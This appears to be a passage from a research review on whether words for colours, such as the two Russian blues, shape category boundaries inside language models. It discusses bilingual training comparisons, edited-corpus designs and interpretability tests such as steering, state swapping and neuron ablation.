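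The researchers first rotated the hidden states of one model to match those of another as closely as possible, using 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and 50 contrasts, such as white and red, or individualism and collectivism. For each contrast, they measured where every concept lies on the line between the two ends:

disagreement = average of |position in model A − position in model B|

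If "wedding dress" lies at 0.4 on the line from white to red in one model and 0.9 in the other, it adds 0.5 to the total before averaging.

The baseline is the average disagreement between English-only models trained from different random starting points, called seeds. The researchers subtracted it from every result, so a result above zero exceeds ordinary variation between seeds.

A bilingual model trained for as long as an English-only model trains on half as much English, and one given the same amount of English trains for twice as long. The researchers ran both comparisons, each with shared and with separate English documents. Every bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in its second language, about 50 million tokens of each.

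| What the two models have in common | English-only model | English documents | Disagreement between English-only models | Median extra disagreement with bilingual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | Shared | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | Separate | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | Shared | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | Separate | 3.20 | 0.32 |

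All 32 results, for eight languages in four comparisons, were above zero. The extra disagreement was only 7 to 17% of the ordinary disagreement. When the amount of English was the same, it was no larger than the standard deviation among the English-only comparisons, 0.18. The 32 results are not independent, because all eight languages are compared with the same English-only reference, and an unusual reference would raise them all. Each bilingual model came from a single seed. The consistent direction makes an effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

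The extra disagreement peaked in the middle layers and was still higher in the last layers than at the input. It was already present at the first saved checkpoint, after 500 steps. Its average over the comparisons with shared documents stayed at 0.386 when the rotation was fitted to the hidden states instead of the input representations. A more flexible transformation raised it to 0.580.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 100 words for ordinary physical things, such as parts of the body. They expected culture to matter less for these words, but the extra disagreement was larger, at 0.483 compared with 0.386 for the main concepts. The second language had therefore shifted English representations in general.

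A boundary effect is much more specific, because it requires two shades to move apart when the second language gives them different names, and two equally spaced shades to stay where they are when it gives them the same name. *Double Trouble* compares pairs such as white and red or black and gold, which are far apart in any language, and includes no neighbouring shades. It also doesn't test whether the shifts changed anything the models write.

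Subject matter also varies between languages. The training text combines conversations with children, children's books, educational material and subtitles, in proportions that depend on how much of each is available in a language. An English–Persian model therefore differs from other bilingual models in its mix of text as well as in its languages. Mixed-language documents are a smaller worry, since a search flagged 0.385% of the 3.2 million documents.

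Two of the eight languages, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, would allow a test of boundaries. Both are Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, but Ukrainian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, *blakytnyy* and *syniy*, while Bulgarian ordinarily uses *sin* for both. A researcher could measure the distance between "light blue" and "dark blue" in English sentences in English–Ukrainian and English–Bulgarian models. The English phrases and their tokens would be identical in both, which removes the usual objection to using colour words as stimuli. If the words of the second language shape the categories, the distance should be larger in the English–Ukrainian models, and "light green" and "dark green" should show no such difference. The test would need several seeds for each language. Colour codes would probably fail as stimuli because the models' 100 million tokens of training data, mostly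 children's text, can't contain many of them.

### Related languages as separate cases

A researcher who can't train models may want to compare many languages in an existing model instead. The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which covered 196 concepts in 81 languages, shows why using many languages gives less evidence than one might expect.

Eighty-one languages form 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs, and each language appears in 80 of them. If the model has learned Basque badly, all 80 pairs with Basque will look dissimilar. Treating them as 80 independent findings would make the conclusions seem far more certain than they are. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by estimating an effect for each language and adding half of each of the two languages' effects to the prediction for a pair. They dropped Javanese because more than half of its usable word representations were identical. They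 also excluded languages whose available Wikipedia text was mostly machine-generated.

Languages also resemble one another because they share ancestors or neighbours. In both models and all four groups of concepts, the less closely related two languages were, the more their patterns of distances differed. Geographic distance had a consistent effect only for the group that includes colour, time, numbers and tools. For example, Icelandic words for concepts such as "green" were closer to the Scots words than to the Marathi words, although by the study's measure Icelandic is more closely related to Marathi.

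The measure of relatedness is based on how similar two languages' words sound, and its word list overlaps with the list of concepts. Languages with similar words also tend to share tokens, so spelling may explain part of the apparent effect of ancestry. The study provides little evidence about blue, because the standard list it draws on has words for red, green, yellow, white and black but not for blue.

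For the colour experiment, Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian all separate light from dark blue, but their words have a common history and their speakers have lived side by side for centuries. Finding the gap in all three would be closer to one confirmation than to three. Pairs of relatives that divide blue differently are more useful, and each pair should come from a different branch or family:

| Branch or family | Separate words for two blues | One main word for blue |
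|---|---|---|
| Slavic | Ukrainian (*blakytnyy*, *syniy*) | Bulgarian (*sin*) |
| Romance | Italian (*azzurro*, *blu*) | French (*bleu*) |
| Turkic | Turkish (*mavi*, *lacivert*) | Tatar (*zängär*) |

If the gap appears in the first language of each pair but not in the second, ancestry doesn't easily explain the three cases. Naming tests would first have to confirm every entry. The Tatar entry is the least certain, because Tatar speakers also use Russian, which may influence the Tatar they write.

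### Changing only the labels

Even careful comparisons between languages don't settle whether the words themselves cause the categories. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* answers that question for an artificial network by changing only the words.

The network models 12 areas of the human cortex, with 625 excitatory cells in each, and strengthens the connections between cells that are active together. It first received two shades of blue, two shades of green and the sound patterns of words, with no link between the colours and the words. The researchers then copied the network. One copy learned a single word for both blues, as in English, and the other learned a separate word for each, as in Russian. Both learned a single word for the greens. Since the copies were identical until then, any difference between them must come from the words they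 learned. The researchers repeated this with 16 starting networks.

The distances given earlier cover all the relevant areas, including those that process words, so part of the difference between the two copies arises because two different words are further apart than one word used twice. The visual areas are a better guide to the colour categories.

| Visual areas | Distance between the blues | Distance between the greens |
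|---|---|---|
| Before learning words | 7.27 | 7.18 |
| After Russian-style labels | 7.62 | 6.75 |
| After English-style labels | 7.02 | 6.76 |

Two words pushed the blues about 5% further apart, and one word pulled them about 3% closer together. The difference between the two copies is about 9% in the visual areas, compared with 51% over all areas. This is direct evidence that labels can change a representation that existed before them, and that most of the measured difference can be in areas close to the words. A language model may likewise show a large difference where it is about to name a colour and a small one elsewhere.

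The network is a poor guide to the size of any effect in a language model. It was given only two blues, so there was no range of shades in which a boundary could fall, and the researchers decided in advance how many cells the two would share. It was also trained on colours before words, whereas a text-only model learns about colours from words. The researchers support their model by comparing it with the brain responses of Greek speakers, who reacted more strongly to an unexpected change between their two blues. However, the recordings of Russian speakers described earlier showed no reliable effect of that kind.

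### An edited corpus

The strongest design would be to train language models on texts that differ only in where one word stops applying and another starts.

The simplest version takes a large body of Russian text and replaces both *goluboy* and *siniy* with one word. A model trained on the edited text should not show the gap between the blues, while a model trained on the original should. The topics, the amount of text and the translations stay the same. The editing is difficult because the two adjectives take different endings, each has its own family of derived words, and *goluboy* is also slang for a gay man. Merging two words also removes information, which might affect the model in other ways, so a third model should be trained on text that instead merges two equally common words unrelated to colour.

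This version can delete a boundary but can't easily move one. Text rarely says exactly which blue a writer had in mind, so nobody could decide which uses of *siniy* to change. An invented boundary avoids this difficulty as well as the published literature. A researcher could build it on the copied languages of Schäfer and colleagues, in which two versions of English differ only in their tokens:

1. Divide a collection of English documents at random between the two versions. Both then cover the same topics, and neither contains translations of the other. The researcher decides how much text each one gets.
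2. Choose seven greens in equal steps from light to dark, all of the same hue. English has one word for them.
3. Add sentences that give a colour code and its name. The first version always uses "green". The second uses two invented words, "glorp" for the lighter greens and "blicket" for the darker ones.
4. Train one group of models in which "glorp" ends after the second green, another in which it ends after the fifth, and a third in which the second version has a single invented word for all seven.
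5. Test all the models on colour codes that were not in the added sentences, in text that contains no colour names.

The characters in the colour codes must have the same tokens in both versions so that the stimuli are identical. All the models must also use the same tokeniser, to hold its effect fixed. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) describes 39 models trained to isolate that effect, with vocabularies built for between two and 419 languages.

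If categories follow words, the extra distance should lie between the second and third greens in the first group and between the fifth and sixth in the second, and only when the surrounding text is in the second version of English. If it appears in both versions, the model has one shared set of categories that the invented words have changed. If it falls in the same place in both groups, the characters of the codes are a more likely cause than the words. Placing the boundary near opposite ends in the two groups also controls for word frequency, since "glorp" is the rarer word in one group and the more common word in the other.

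### Cost and distance from large models

Three groups with four seeds each make 12 models, the number that Shao and colleagues trained. Each of their models had 1.35 billion parameters and was trained on 143 billion tokens, which took about 6,144 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. Training 12 such models would take about 74,000 hours, which a company or a national computing centre could afford but most university groups could not.

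Smaller models cost much less. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the amount of text, a model like those in *Double Trouble* needs

6,144 × (0.31 / 1.35) × (0.098 / 143) ≈ 1 hour

The real figure would be higher because small runs use the hardware less efficiently, but even a hundred such models would be cheap to train. A model this small may never learn that similar codes stand for similar colours. Before testing any boundary, a researcher can check whether the distances between the model's hidden states rise with the distances between the colours. If they don't, the researcher needs a larger model or more of the added sentences.

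The added sentences are unlike ordinary text. They repeatedly give the name of an exact shade, and the boundary between the invented words is perfectly sharp. Russian writers almost never give a colour code, and they disagree about the shades in the middle. An effect in the edited corpus would show that a word boundary can create a category in a language model, but not that ordinary Russian text is enough to do so. It also wouldn't show how large the effect is in a model trained on thousands of times more text and then trained further as an assistant.

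Continuing the training of an existing multilingual model would come closer. The researcher adds the sentences with invented words to ordinary text in, say, Russian, and briefly trains a downloadable model on the mixture. Shao and colleagues warn that continued training is hard to interpret because the model may already have seen similar data. This is less of a problem for an invented boundary, which no earlier text contains. But the model would learn the new words after its colour representations had formed, whereas it learned *goluboy* and *siniy* along with everything else. A weak effect could therefore mean that words have little influence on categories, or only that they have little influence once the categories exist.

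## Testing whether the model uses the categories

A boundary effect shows that a model's hidden states for two blues are further apart in Russian text than in English text. It doesn't show that the extra distance affects what the model does, because later layers may not use it.

Work on how models choose an output language shows that a clear internal distinction can have no effect on the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* describes a late layer of a Gemma model in which features clearly separated related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. Changing the hidden state at the end of the prompt did not change the language the model wrote in. Moving an earlier signal in favour of English did change the output, although no set of features captured that signal well. Cacioli similarly found that early layers affected comparisons of numbers more than the layers with the clearest categories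 did.

Nobody appears to have tested this for the two Russian blues. Loyola and colleagues name interventions on the hidden states as future work.

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people and addressed it with verbal interference. In the 2007 study, for example, rehearsing digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage. A researcher can test a model more directly by disabling the parts that handle Russian and checking whether its colour judgements change. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts serves as a control, as the spatial task did in that study.

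### Choosing an odd colour out

The researcher first needs a task in which the model's answer could depend on the categories but doesn't require a colour word. One option is to give the model three colour codes, labelled X, Y and Z, and ask which colour is least like the other two. The model answers with a letter, and the labels are the same in Russian and English prompts. The model should answer immediately, because it may name the colours if it writes out its reasoning.

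Take the series of seven blues with the Russian boundary at the fourth. In the set 1, 3 and 5, the middle colour is equally far from both ends in CIELAB, so the spacing gives no reason to prefer either end. A model that uses the Russian categories should reject 5, the only *siniy*. In the set 3, 5 and 7, it should reject 3, the only *goluboy*. For each set, the researcher calculates

boundary preference = P(the end across the boundary) − P(the other end)

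and averages the two results. A model that simply tends to pick the darkest colour might choose 5 over 1 by 80% to 20%, and 7 over 3 by the same margin. Its preferences would be 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero.

The order of the options also needs to vary. When Cacioli asked models which of two numbers was larger, most of them favoured the first option whatever the numbers were, and Phi favoured the second. Three colours have six possible orders, so the researcher can run all six and average the results.

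A task with an obvious right answer would not reveal a Russian advantage, because a model could score 100% in both languages by matching the characters in the colour codes. Cacioli decided in advance to discard accuracy as a measure if it reached 99% or fell to 51%. Four models scored at least 99.9%, so four of the study's planned hypotheses could not be tested.

In the four accurate models, Cacioli's measure of confidence was still 0.18 to 0.62 higher for pairs on opposite sides of 10 than for equally distant pairs on the same side. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the averages were 8.39 and 7.77. Phi had no such difference, although the boundary explained more of the variation in its hidden-state distances than in any other model's. But Phi was guessing, so its result can't show whether a capable model would ignore a boundary in its hidden states. A researcher using colours should confirm that the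 model can tell a red from two blues before testing it on blues alone.

### Moving a colour across the boundary

If the model shows a boundary preference in Russian, the researcher can test whether the gap in its hidden states causes the preference by moving one colour's hidden state across the gap and repeating the question.

The obvious direction to use is the difference between the average *siniy* state and the average *goluboy* state. But dark blues are also darker, so this direction mixes the category with lightness. Comparing the step across the boundary with the steps on either side separates them. If s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ are the states of four of the blues in Russian text, then

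c = (s₅ − s₃) − ½[(s₃ − s₁) + (s₇ − s₅)]

Suppose the states have only two numbers and are (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 3). Each step adds 1 to the first number, and crossing the boundary also adds 2 to the second. The formula gives (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2), the part due to the boundary. Adding this to blue 3 moves it from (2, 1) to (2, 3). Its straight-line distance to blue 5 falls from 2.24 to 1, and its distance to blue 1 rises from 1 to 2.24. If the model uses these distances, its choice of odd one out should change from blue 5 to blue 1.

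The formula assumes that lightness adds about the same amount at every step. The researcher can check this in the greens, where the same calculation should give a vector close to zero. Several parallel series of blues would give a steadier estimate of the direction, which the researcher should then test on other colour sets.

Any large enough change to a model's hidden states will disturb the model, so the essential control is to make changes of the same size in random directions. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used this control when changing the output language of seven models. Srivastav found the direction that best separated the hidden states of sentences in two languages, then added a multiple of it while the model was writing. In one layer of a small Qwen model, adding the English-to-Chinese direction made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random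 directions at the same size.

Srivastav also removed the direction. If d is the direction scaled to length 1 and m is the average state, the new state is

h′ = h − [(h − m) · d] d

Adding a direction to the model's internal state tests whether it can change behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model relies on it. Removal leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Removing the direction in early and middle layers barely affected Chinese output, but removing it at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. Srivastav does not treat the layer 24 result as proof that the direction is strictly necessary, because the model may have fallen back on English.

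The size of the push matters too. The same Qwen model answered 92% of a set of school science questions correctly without a push and 80.5% with a moderate push towards Chinese. With a strong push, it wrote only Chinese and gave no valid answers. Strong pushes broke the output in every model that Srivastav tested through its full depth, usually from about three-quarters of the way through the layers. A colour study should therefore check after every push that the model still answers with X, Y or Z and can still pick out the red.

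*Decoder-as-a-Probe (2026)* steered colours in models that process images. It estimated directions using an English prompt and tested them with questions in English and Chinese. The best method changed the answer to the intended colour 83.5% of the time in English and 83.0% in Chinese. Steering does not always transfer this well between languages. For a set of concepts labelled "names", success fell from 43.8% in English to 11.7% in Chinese. The colour result is consistent with the two languages sharing representations of colour, but the model answered with colour words, and the study did not test shades near a boundary.

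A direction that works in both languages may be less specific than it seems. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation (2026)* found that directions for figures of speech, estimated in one language, worked in others. But in a check with English and Chinese, directions built from other figures of speech also increased the intended one on average. For colour, steering along the blue/green direction would be a useful extra control.

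A failed push is hard to interpret without a successful one for comparison. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models (2026)* used pictures of colour words printed in coloured ink, such as "RED" in red. The researchers pushed the list of numbers that an image model produced for each picture in different directions. Pushing along the direction for the written word worked consistently, but pushing along the direction for the ink colour worked only 36.67% of the time. The model may not use ink colour much, or the researchers may have estimated its direction poorly. In a Russian experiment, a push across the boundary between blue and green would help to distinguish between these explanations, since it should work in both languages.

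### Swapping the state of the same colour

The same colour code has a different hidden state in a Russian prompt and an English prompt. Researchers can copy one state into the other prompt, as Körner and colleagues did with nouns, and see whether the categories move with it:

1. Run a Russian prompt with three colour codes and record the hidden state at the end of each code, in every layer.
2. Run the English version, which has the same codes in the same order.
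3. At one layer, replace the English states of the three codes with the Russian ones, and let the model finish.
4. Repeat for every layer, then do the whole procedure in the other direction.

The states are identical at the input layer, so swapping them there should change nothing. If the swap changes anything, the procedure contains a mistake.

A change at a later layer could occur because the Russian state carries a Russian category for that shade, or only because it carries a general signal that the text is Russian. *Language Defaults Before Content* shows how to separate these explanations by varying the source of the copied state. The researchers took states from prompts that the model translated well and copied them into prompts that it translated badly. They copied the state for the same sentence, the state for a different sentence, or the average over all successful prompts. They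 also tried adding the difference between the averages for successful and failed prompts to the existing state.

At layer 16 of the Gemma model, all four sources switched the translation into English about equally well, so the copied states supplied a language, not the content of a sentence. The content began to transfer one layer later. On four-option reading questions, copying the state for the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Copying the state for a different question gave 26%, about chance. Without that comparison, the researchers could easily have mistaken the language signal at layer 16 for meaning.

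In the colour version, the sources would be the Russian state for the same blue, the Russian state for a different blue, the average Russian state over all the colours, and the Russian average minus the English average. If the English prompt gains a boundary preference only with the state for the same blue, that state carries the blue's category. If adding the difference between the averages works just as well, the model has received only the information that the text is Russian, and later layers have applied the boundary.

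The model might also apply the Russian boundary only when it compares the three colours, without changing the colour states. Swapping those states would then have no effect, and the researcher would need to swap the state at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. In late layers, that state may already contain the answer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found this in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. From layer 30 of 36, copying in the final state from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer letter in at least 95% of cases.

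They solved this by designing each pair of prompts so that each kind of information would lead to a different letter. A colour study can do this by labelling the dark blue X in the Russian prompt and Y in the English one. If the model then answers X to the English prompt, the swap copied a letter, but if it answers Y more often than before, the swap moved a preference for the category.

### Switching off what is specific to Russian

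The closest equivalent of verbal interference is to disable the parts of the model that work mainly for Russian. Activity is a poor guide to finding them, because a neuron can be active whenever the text is Russian and still make no difference to the output. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore selected neurons by disabling them and measuring how much the model's performance dropped. In tests on English, Chinese and Vietnamese, disabling the neurons that mattered for one language reduced performance most in that language and had little effect on the others.

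The method of disabling a model's components also affects the result. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, that set the language of Qwen3-VL's answers. They asked the model about coloured shapes in German, French and Chinese. Setting the heads' output to zero changed the answers to English in 99.6% of German cases and 88.4% of French cases, but in no Chinese cases. Replacing the output with its average for English questions changed all the answers to English.

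Chinese survived the zeroing of the 16 heads because the model carried it in two places. Zeroing those heads together with 64 others changed 90% of the Chinese answers to English, but zeroing the 64 alone changed none. Russian might also have a second copy. If a boundary preference survives when the researcher zeroes one set of parts, the categories could be independent of Russian, or the model could have a spare route. To rule out the spare route, the researcher should first ask the model to name blues in Russian, to check that the disabling worked.

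The researcher should then measure the boundary preference again in both languages and, as a control, repeat the measurement with the same number of randomly chosen parts disabled in the same layers. English choices should barely change. If they change as much as the Russian ones, the researcher has disabled something general, such as the ability to read colour codes.

### Which result favours which answer

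The table sets out the expected results for the three answers. "Preference" means the boundary preference in the odd-one-out test.

| Test | Shared, with two blues | Follows each language | Shared, relabelled at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Preference in both languages | Preference in Russian only | No preference in either language |
| Move a light blue along the *goluboy*/*siniy* direction | Choices change in both languages | Choices change in Russian, and little or not at all in English | Russian names change, but choices don't |
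| Put Russian colour states into the English prompt | No change | English gains the Russian preference | No change |
| Switch off the parts specific to Russian | Preference remains | Russian preference disappears | Russian names fail, but choices don't change |

Swapping can't distinguish shared categories from relabelling, because neither predicts a change. The test without any intervention can distinguish them, provided that the model names the Russian blues correctly. The naming condition is needed because a model with a single shared blue would also show no preference, but it would confuse the two Russian names.

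The least certain prediction is that moving a colour along the Russian direction will do little in English text. Later layers might respond to that direction in any language, even if English text never produces it. English may also be harder to disrupt. In all of Srivastav's comparisons of English with another language, pushing a model towards English worked in more layers and at more strengths than pushing it away. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, pushing from Chinese to English succeeded in 82.5% of outputs, compared with 6.6% for English to Chinese. Applying the Russian direction to English text also pushes the model away from English, so the researcher should apply the English direction to Russian text as well and compare the two.

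### What interventions have found about shared concepts

Existing interventions mostly support the view that languages share a concept, which the model turns into a word at a late stage. Gandikota and colleagues asked a model questions such as "What shape is the green marker?" in four languages. They then ran the model on a different picture with a question in another language, and copied the output of the heads that read the image into the original run. The model named the shape in the other picture 82% of the time, always in the language of the original question. Copying the output of the 16 language heads instead changed the language of the answer 95.3% of the time and never changed the shape. Copying the output of random heads changed almost nothing.

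Like MILL, the shapes have ready equivalents in all four languages, so the result doesn't show what happens when one language has two words where another has one. The heads are also partly specific to the task. When drawings of objects replaced the plain shapes, the same 32 image-reading heads moved the concept in only 9.8% of cases, while heads found by a new search did so in 86.1%. A researcher studying blues would also need to run a new search.

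*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trained nine models to test whether English causes this sharing. Eight were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90% of the text. The ninth was trained on only the other four languages, in equal parts. All nine used tokenisers built from equal amounts of text in each language.

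The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders, separate programs that reproduce part of a model's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature in one layer can contribute to all the later layers, so they could trace how a meaning in the middle of the model leads to a word at the end. To score how multilingual a feature is, they took the text sequences in which it was active and calculated the entropy of their split between languages, as in the naming test, but rescaled it to run from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature active equally often in all five. If 80% of the sequences are in English and 5% are in each of the other languages, the feature scores 0.48.

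In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The model without English had the same pattern, so sharing in the middle layers doesn't require English. The smaller, four-layer models did not show this pattern. English still had some influence, since the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English text increased.

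The researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activity recorded from a translated prompt. This made the equivalent word in the new language much more likely, but they usually had to change other features or try different strengths before it became the top prediction. These late features therefore control most, but not all, of the choice of output language.

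This fits relabelling, with two reservations. The models had at most 178 million parameters, although Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar profile. A high score also doesn't show that a feature covers the same things in every language, since one that is active for *goluboy* in Russian and for every kind of blue in English could score as fully shared. The researcher would need to plot its activity across the seven blues in each language to see the difference.

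### Whether one language can be changed alone

Interventions on Russian are easier to interpret if they don't affect other languages. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how separately three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters represent different languages. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the vectors the model uses to predict a word and its translation, which gives a direction from one language to the other.

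They then measured the overlap between directions. An ordinary dot product can mislead because some of a model's numbers vary much more than others, so they divided by that variation:

overlap(u, v) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Σ measures how much the numbers in the model's word vectors vary and how they vary together. Suppose each vector has two numbers, which are unrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary dot product of 4 − 1 = 3, which suggests that they overlap. The correction divides each term by its variance, giving 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the directions are independent.

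By this measure, most pairs of directions that had no language in common were close to independent. The researchers note that random directions would also be close to independent in so many dimensions, which makes the exceptions more informative. The exceptions followed known relationships between languages. The four Germanic languages formed a pyramid-like shape with one language near each corner, and related languages were closer together. Directions involving German overlapped with one for capital letters, so some of the overlap came from spelling habits.

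Switching off Russian may therefore affect Ukrainian and Bulgarian more than English, which matters if Bulgarian is the comparison language. The study didn't test this, because all its languages use the Latin alphabet. It also relied on single-token words, and on machine translations for four of the languages.

Marinov and colleagues found that adding a language direction raised the odds of words in that language but gave little control over longer text. This seems to conflict with Srivastav's near-complete language switches. However, Marinov and colleagues tried only a few layers and small strengths, whereas Srivastav searched most models layer by layer and used much larger strengths. In the colour experiment, the shift in the odds of answering X, Y or Z is a more sensitive measure than whether the answer changes.

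### Linking colours to objects across languages

*Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) comes closer to a colour experiment, since its task makes a model combine an image with colour words. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues showed models a picture of two objects, such as a cyan cube and a yellow cone. The text stated which item each coloured object contained, and a question asked which item the cone contained. The model had to identify the cone as yellow and then find the item that went with yellow. The text and the question could be in different languages, while the picture and the correct item stayed the same.

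Two models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, did the task. The researchers measured accuracy and the margin, which is the log-probability of the right item minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 5.45 means the right item is about 230 times as probable as the wrong one, and a margin of 2.80 means it is about 16 times as probable.

| Text | Question | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA margin | Qwen accuracy | Qwen margin |
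|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99.5% | 5.45 | 100% | 5.85 |
| English | French | 99.0% | 5.20 | 100% | 6.15 |
| English | Arabic | 94.0% | 3.40 | 100% | 6.67 |
| Mandarin | Mandarin | 98.5% | 4.95 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 97.5% | 4.55 | 97.5% | 4.43 |
| Mandarin | Arabic | 90.0% | 2.80 | 100% | 4.85 |
| Arabic | Mandarin | 90.5% | 2.85 | 95.0% | 3.76 |

Most of the variation is in the margin rather than in accuracy. Qwen was always right when both the text and the question were in Mandarin, but its margin was much smaller than in English. Mixing languages had a less consistent effect. In LLaVA, mixing distant languages roughly halved the margin, while mixing closely related ones worked better, with margins of at least 5 for all combinations within the Germanic and Romance groups. Qwen's highest margin, however, came from an English text with an Arabic question.

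Prompt length may explain part of LLaVA's difficulty with Arabic. Arabic prompts averaged 1,850 tokens, compared with 1,450 in English, and 12% of them were cut off for being too long. In this comparison, which did not mix languages, the researchers report a margin 2.55 lower for Arabic than for English. Their main results put the difference at only 0.90, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A colour study should keep every prompt within the token limit, because a missing colour code could look like a missing category.

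The researchers also swapped the hidden states of the two objects at each layer of LLaVA and measured how far the correct item's score fell. With one language, the score fell most around layer 15. With two languages, the largest drop came around layer 20 and was smaller, with the smallest for Mandarin and Arabic. A researcher who chose a layer using only English prompts could therefore swap colour states too early in a mixed-language prompt, find no effect and wrongly conclude that the languages shared the categories.
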